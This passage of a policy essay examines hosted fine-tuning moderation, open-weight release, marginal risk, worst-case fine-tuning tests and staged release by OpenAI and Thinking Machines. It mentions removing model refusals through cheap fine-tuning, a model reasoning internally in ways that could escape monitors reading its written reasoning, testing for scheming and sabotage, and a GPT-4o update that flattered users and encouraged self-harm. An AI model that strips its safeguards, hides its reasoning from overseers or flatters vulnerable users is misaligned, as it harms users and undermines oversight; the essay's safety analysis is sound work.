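- hostile share of flagged jobs: 5 / 105 ≈ 5%

If the provider blocked every flagged job, it would turn away about 20 honest customers for each attacker and still let five hostile jobs through. That ratio depends on the number of hostile jobs, which is invented. If there were 100, about a third of the flagged jobs would be hostile. The audit is more useful for choosing which jobs a person should read, since reading 105 jobs is far easier than reading 10,000. But at the same rate, the audit would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 jobs on a service as large as OpenAI's.

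Customers of existing services already complain about such mistakes. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 described a $500 job that OpenAI had rejected for "harassment". The customer said the data taught the model a specialised programming language and did not include "a single negative word". A reply on OpenAI's behalf apologised and asked for a support request. OpenAI's support chatbot then said the company had not charged for the failed job.

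Other complaints are harder to judge. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after accepting it for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's public moderation tool had found nothing wrong with the file. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* reports the same mismatch, as does *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024), about Microsoft's service. But that tool is a poor guide, since it missed most of the openly harmful examples in the 2023 study. A provider that wants effective screening needs something stricter, and it would make sense to be strictest with the most capable models.

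*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* provides better evidence of an error. A customer repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed a safety evaluation that the first had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. According to *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, in February 2026 OpenAI finished training a customer's model but marked the job as failed because the evaluation itself kept breaking down.

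We cannot tell from these threads how common the mistakes are, because people whose jobs succeed have little reason to post and outsiders cannot inspect the data. The closest thing to an error rate comes from *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, where one customer counted about 100 wrongly flagged images in 22,000, or 0.5%. This is a rate per image, so we cannot use it to work out how many jobs OpenAI wrongly rejects. In the same thread, someone who had looked up another customer's file on OpenAI's behalf acknowledged that OpenAI's systems sometimes block images by mistake and offered to identify the flagged ones.

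Customers whose datasets are rejected often get little help finding the cause. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer removed the examples that looked harmful, but OpenAI still rejected the rest, so the customer asked for the platform to show which examples were at fault. That would be fairer to honest customers, but an attacker could use the same information to revise a dataset until it passed. A provider could limit this risk by giving the details only to organisations whose identity it has verified. OpenAI already set that condition for access to reinforcement fine-tuning.

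## The case for releasing weights, at once or in stages

If a provider wrongly rejects a fine-tuning job, the customer can only change the data or appeal, whereas someone with downloaded weights doesn't need permission. Supporters of open weights think this freedom is valuable both to people who use AI and to those who study its dangers. They differ over timing. Some developers publish weights on the day they announce a model, while others offer only hosted access at first.

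### What people can do with the weights

One benefit of releasing weights is privacy, because firms can adapt an open model using sensitive data without sending the data to another company. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, gives the example of Security-BERT, a detector of cyber threats fine-tuned from an open model.

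Hosted services try to match this with promises. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker. Its *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says that customers own everything they put on the service and that the company never trains on it. Customers also get encryption and private network connections. That is probably enough for many firms, but their data still ends up on someone else's machines.

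Some open models are now small enough to run on a laptop. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes one that uses about 20 gigabytes of memory. The company's researchers took it on a flight, where it built a simple flight simulator with no internet connection.

A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer stops supporting it, whereas OpenAI's customers are about to lose their fine-tuning service. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so a customer who dislikes one host can move to another. Tinker itself mostly offers models that other developers have published, including DeepSeek's and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

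Researchers also benefit from released weights, though they can learn a lot without them. Betley and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. But Zhang and colleagues needed open-weight models to find that refusals depend on a small number of directions in the weights, because computing a gradient requires the weights. NTIA concluded that most useful testing requires the weights, though they are not enough for exhaustive testing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model.

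Inkling 2 Mini shows what such research might look like. It runs its middle layers three times for every token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. This could make the model harder to monitor for safety, because people do that partly by reading its written reasoning. Thinking Machines therefore also released a research version in which the number of passes can vary. When the company increased the passes from one to three, the length of task the model could manage without written reasoning rose from 16 seconds to 37. The reasoning it did write got shorter but stayed legible. Researchers with the weights can repeat these tests and examine the model's internal workings, which an ordinary API would not allow.

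*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) opens with a political argument for releasing weights. Every model carries the assumptions of the people who trained it, and open weights let others inspect and revise those assumptions. Without strong open models, the expertise needed to train and run AI may become concentrated in a few laboratories. Shevlane objected that downloading a model gives people no say in how others use it. That is true, but downloading does make them less dependent on the company that built the model. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in open weights because it sells fine-tuning of open-weight models.

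### The risk that a release adds

Criminals get these freedoms too. The usual argument for accepting this is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing models and tools. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine, from an older open-weight model or by tricking a closed one, releasing another set of weights adds little risk.

NTIA's 2024 report used this test and advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. According to its public safety chapter, no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. Information may not be the main obstacle anyway, because making such a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. In cybersecurity, attackers could already download free tools. The chapter suggested that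 the biggest near-term increase in risk might come from phishing and similar deception.

The chapter was less confident about the future, describing the marginal risk as unclear. It called for research comparing what people could get by tricking a closed model with what they could get by modifying an open one. It also acknowledged that a provider can screen data and add safety examples during hosted fine-tuning, but that these measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

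Models have improved a great deal since then. Meta has rated one of its own models, without safeguards, as high risk for chemical and biological misuse. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Monitoring could still be the right policy if governments are willing to act on what they find, but the claim that AI adds nothing to a search engine no longer supports it.

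Another weakness of the marginal risk test is that each release raises the baseline for the next, so the test works well for judging one release but poorly for judging the cumulative risk of a series. Suppose each new release adds 5% to the risk from the models already available, and each developer reasonably considers 5% too little to matter. After fifteen releases the risk has doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), though no developer has made a decision that looked reckless.

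The law has mostly left these judgements to developers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) surveyed the rules as of July 2025 for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The United States had no enforceable framework for open-weight models. The European Union had just published a voluntary code of practice for complying with its AI Act. The code recommended the same core safety measures before release for open and closed models. Because developers can hardly monitor open weights after release, it encouraged them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and user warnings. China's rules for generative AI also covered open and closed models, but dealt mainly with issues such as content control and intellectual property.

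No rule in that survey required a developer to offer hosted access instead of publishing weights. Thinking Machines, an American company, published Inkling 2 Mini's weights on 20 November 2026, so the United States had evidently not imposed a general ban on doing so by then.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Since the law did not settle the matter, OpenAI had to decide for itself in 2025 whether gpt-oss was safe to publish. It would have learned little from testing the finished model's refusals, because users could remove them so cheaply. Its researchers instead ran a worst-case fine-tuning test, which measures how dangerous a model becomes when someone trains it for harm. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported the results that August.

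The researchers tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the resulting models with other open and closed models on tests of severe risks. Even the modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss might add a little to what other open-weight models could do, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

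This was a much better test than checking whether the original model refused. It was also fairly demanding, since OpenAI knows more about training models than almost any criminal group does. But it covered only two fields, leaving out fraud and harassment, among others. A test score is also an uncertain guide to whether someone could carry out a real attack.

Fine-tuning methods will improve, and someone may eventually get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI managed in 2025. By then there will probably be stronger open-weight models to misuse, so the marginal risk from gpt-oss may fall even as its absolute danger rises. OpenAI cannot undo the release if it was a mistake. Casper and colleagues found that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month.

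OpenAI also chose the tests, set the threshold and made the decision. Another company could run the same kind of test and make a different decision because it accepted more risk.

### Hosted fine-tuning as a stage before release

In July 2026 Thinking Machines combined a worst-case fine-tuning test with other evidence when it assessed its first models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It tested whether the models had dangerous knowledge and could put it to use. It also tested how they responded to harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages, and to harmless requests that looked similar. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release, including FAR.AI, which looked at weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for signs of scheming and sabotage.

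Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It had also considered whether Inkling's image and audio capabilities, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. This was sensible, because a model can increase risk without being the most capable one available.

For later models, the company proposed staged release, which widens access step by step. The idea is that safety depends on the world as well as the model. For example, publishing a model's weights is less dangerous if software companies have had time to fix the flaws it can find. But defenders need access to capable models to do that work, and wider access also helps attackers. Monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders are ways to manage this conflict. At each step the company would choose "the most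 open option the evidence supports", and it could later release a model it had held back.

Thinking Machines has not put every model through the same stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling's weights were available at launch, while Inkling-Small's were to follow after testing. The company's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) announced the release of Inkling-Small's weights about two weeks later.

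| Model | Total parameters | Announced | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion | 15 July 2026 | Same day |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 15 July 2026, as a preview | 30 July 2026 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 5 November 2026 | Planned for the following week |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 20 November 2026 | Same day |

The clearest example of hosted fine-tuning as a stage before release is Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that customers could use and fine-tune the model on Tinker while the weights stayed private. Customers could not download their checkpoints, the saved versions of models they had trained. The company planned to release the weights and make the checkpoints downloadable the next week, once outside safety testing was complete. Its product page, *Inkling*, now lists the model under "Open weights"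 but gives no release date. The hosted stage therefore lasted about a week if the company kept to its plan, and no more than a month.

Tinker is a better trial run for releasing weights than OpenAI's service would have been. OpenAI's customers chose from a short list of training methods, but Tinker's customers write and control their own training code, which sends the computation to the company's machines. They can therefore try more of what they could do with a downloaded copy. Giving customers this control also makes data screening harder, because their code can select new training data while the job is running, so the provider may never have a complete dataset to check in advance.

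### What a week can reveal

A week is long enough for outside testers to finish work they have already begun, and for users to notice some obvious faults. According to Casper and colleagues, outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Thinking Machines could have done the same if evaluators had found such faults in Inkling 2 Small during its hosted stage.

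Other problems take longer to find. Qi and colleagues published their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo about six weeks after OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for it. OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024, and Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. A one-week stage would have ended well before either result was published. One of the main reasons for having stages was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws in their software, and a week is very little time for that.

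Monitoring customers for misuse works particularly badly if the company has announced when it will release the weights. A hostile customer who expects them next week can wait, then train the model where nobody is watching. A week without detected misuse on Tinker would therefore be weak evidence that people won't misuse the model later.

Releasing weights immediately can be partly defended on the grounds of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the model 31 on its index of general capability, 18 points more than Inkling-Small. It expected the model to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once released, which implies that people could already download stronger Chinese ones. Waiting six months might therefore have achieved little,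 unless this model was unusually good at something dangerous, which a general index cannot rule out.

A short hosted stage seems reasonable for a model that is behind others already available. But it is little evidence of what Thinking Machines would do with a model ahead of all others, when a hosted stage would be most useful and a delay would hurt the company most.

### Different access for different models

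Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which most models could stay open but some might never become freely downloadable. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Özcan and colleagues compare this with UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to its data. Other people could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights.

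Under this proposal, government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and testing methods, which would reduce the problem of developers assessing their own models. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic considered Claude Opus 4 potentially high-risk for weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the risks Anthropic assessed, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous. Still, Anthropic's caution protects people less if another company publishes a model with similar abilities.

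If an approved researcher leaks the weights, the restricted release becomes a public one. Özcan and colleagues would require recipients to meet security standards, which should make leaks less likely but cannot reverse one. Hosted fine-tuning and sandboxes avoid this risk because outsiders never receive the weights, but they also give researchers less freedom. The choice therefore depends on whether a project needs the weights.

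Licences don't solve the problem either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. The tiers would need cooperation from the major developers and their governments, but Özcan and colleagues found no international agreement on how to handle open-weight models.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Staged and tiered release can delay publication, but neither makes it reversible. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People have also shared thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Filters that run alongside a model don't prevent this, because someone with a copy can switch them off.

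Tamper-resistant safeguards are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, but so far a user with enough data and further training can undo any model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues therefore think the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult and expensive. That would still improve on refusals that cost twenty cents to remove, and it could stop people who lack money or expertise.

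Developers can leave dangerous material out of the original training data. Removing the model's refusals then doesn't expose that material, and an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model. Chan and colleagues doubted that a group seeking chemical weapons could easily do this. Casper and colleagues review several studies that found filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological risks. The effect seems to last better when developers filter out a whole area of science than when they try to prevent a type of behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests.

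The results are uneven, though, and one version of the method did not work for gpt-oss. Another added less than 1% to training computation but threw out many harmless documents. Hacking is a harder case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Thinking Machines calls removing dangerous capabilities an active research question. Developers also have to choose what to filter before they train the model, and may discover a mistake only after a long, expensive run.
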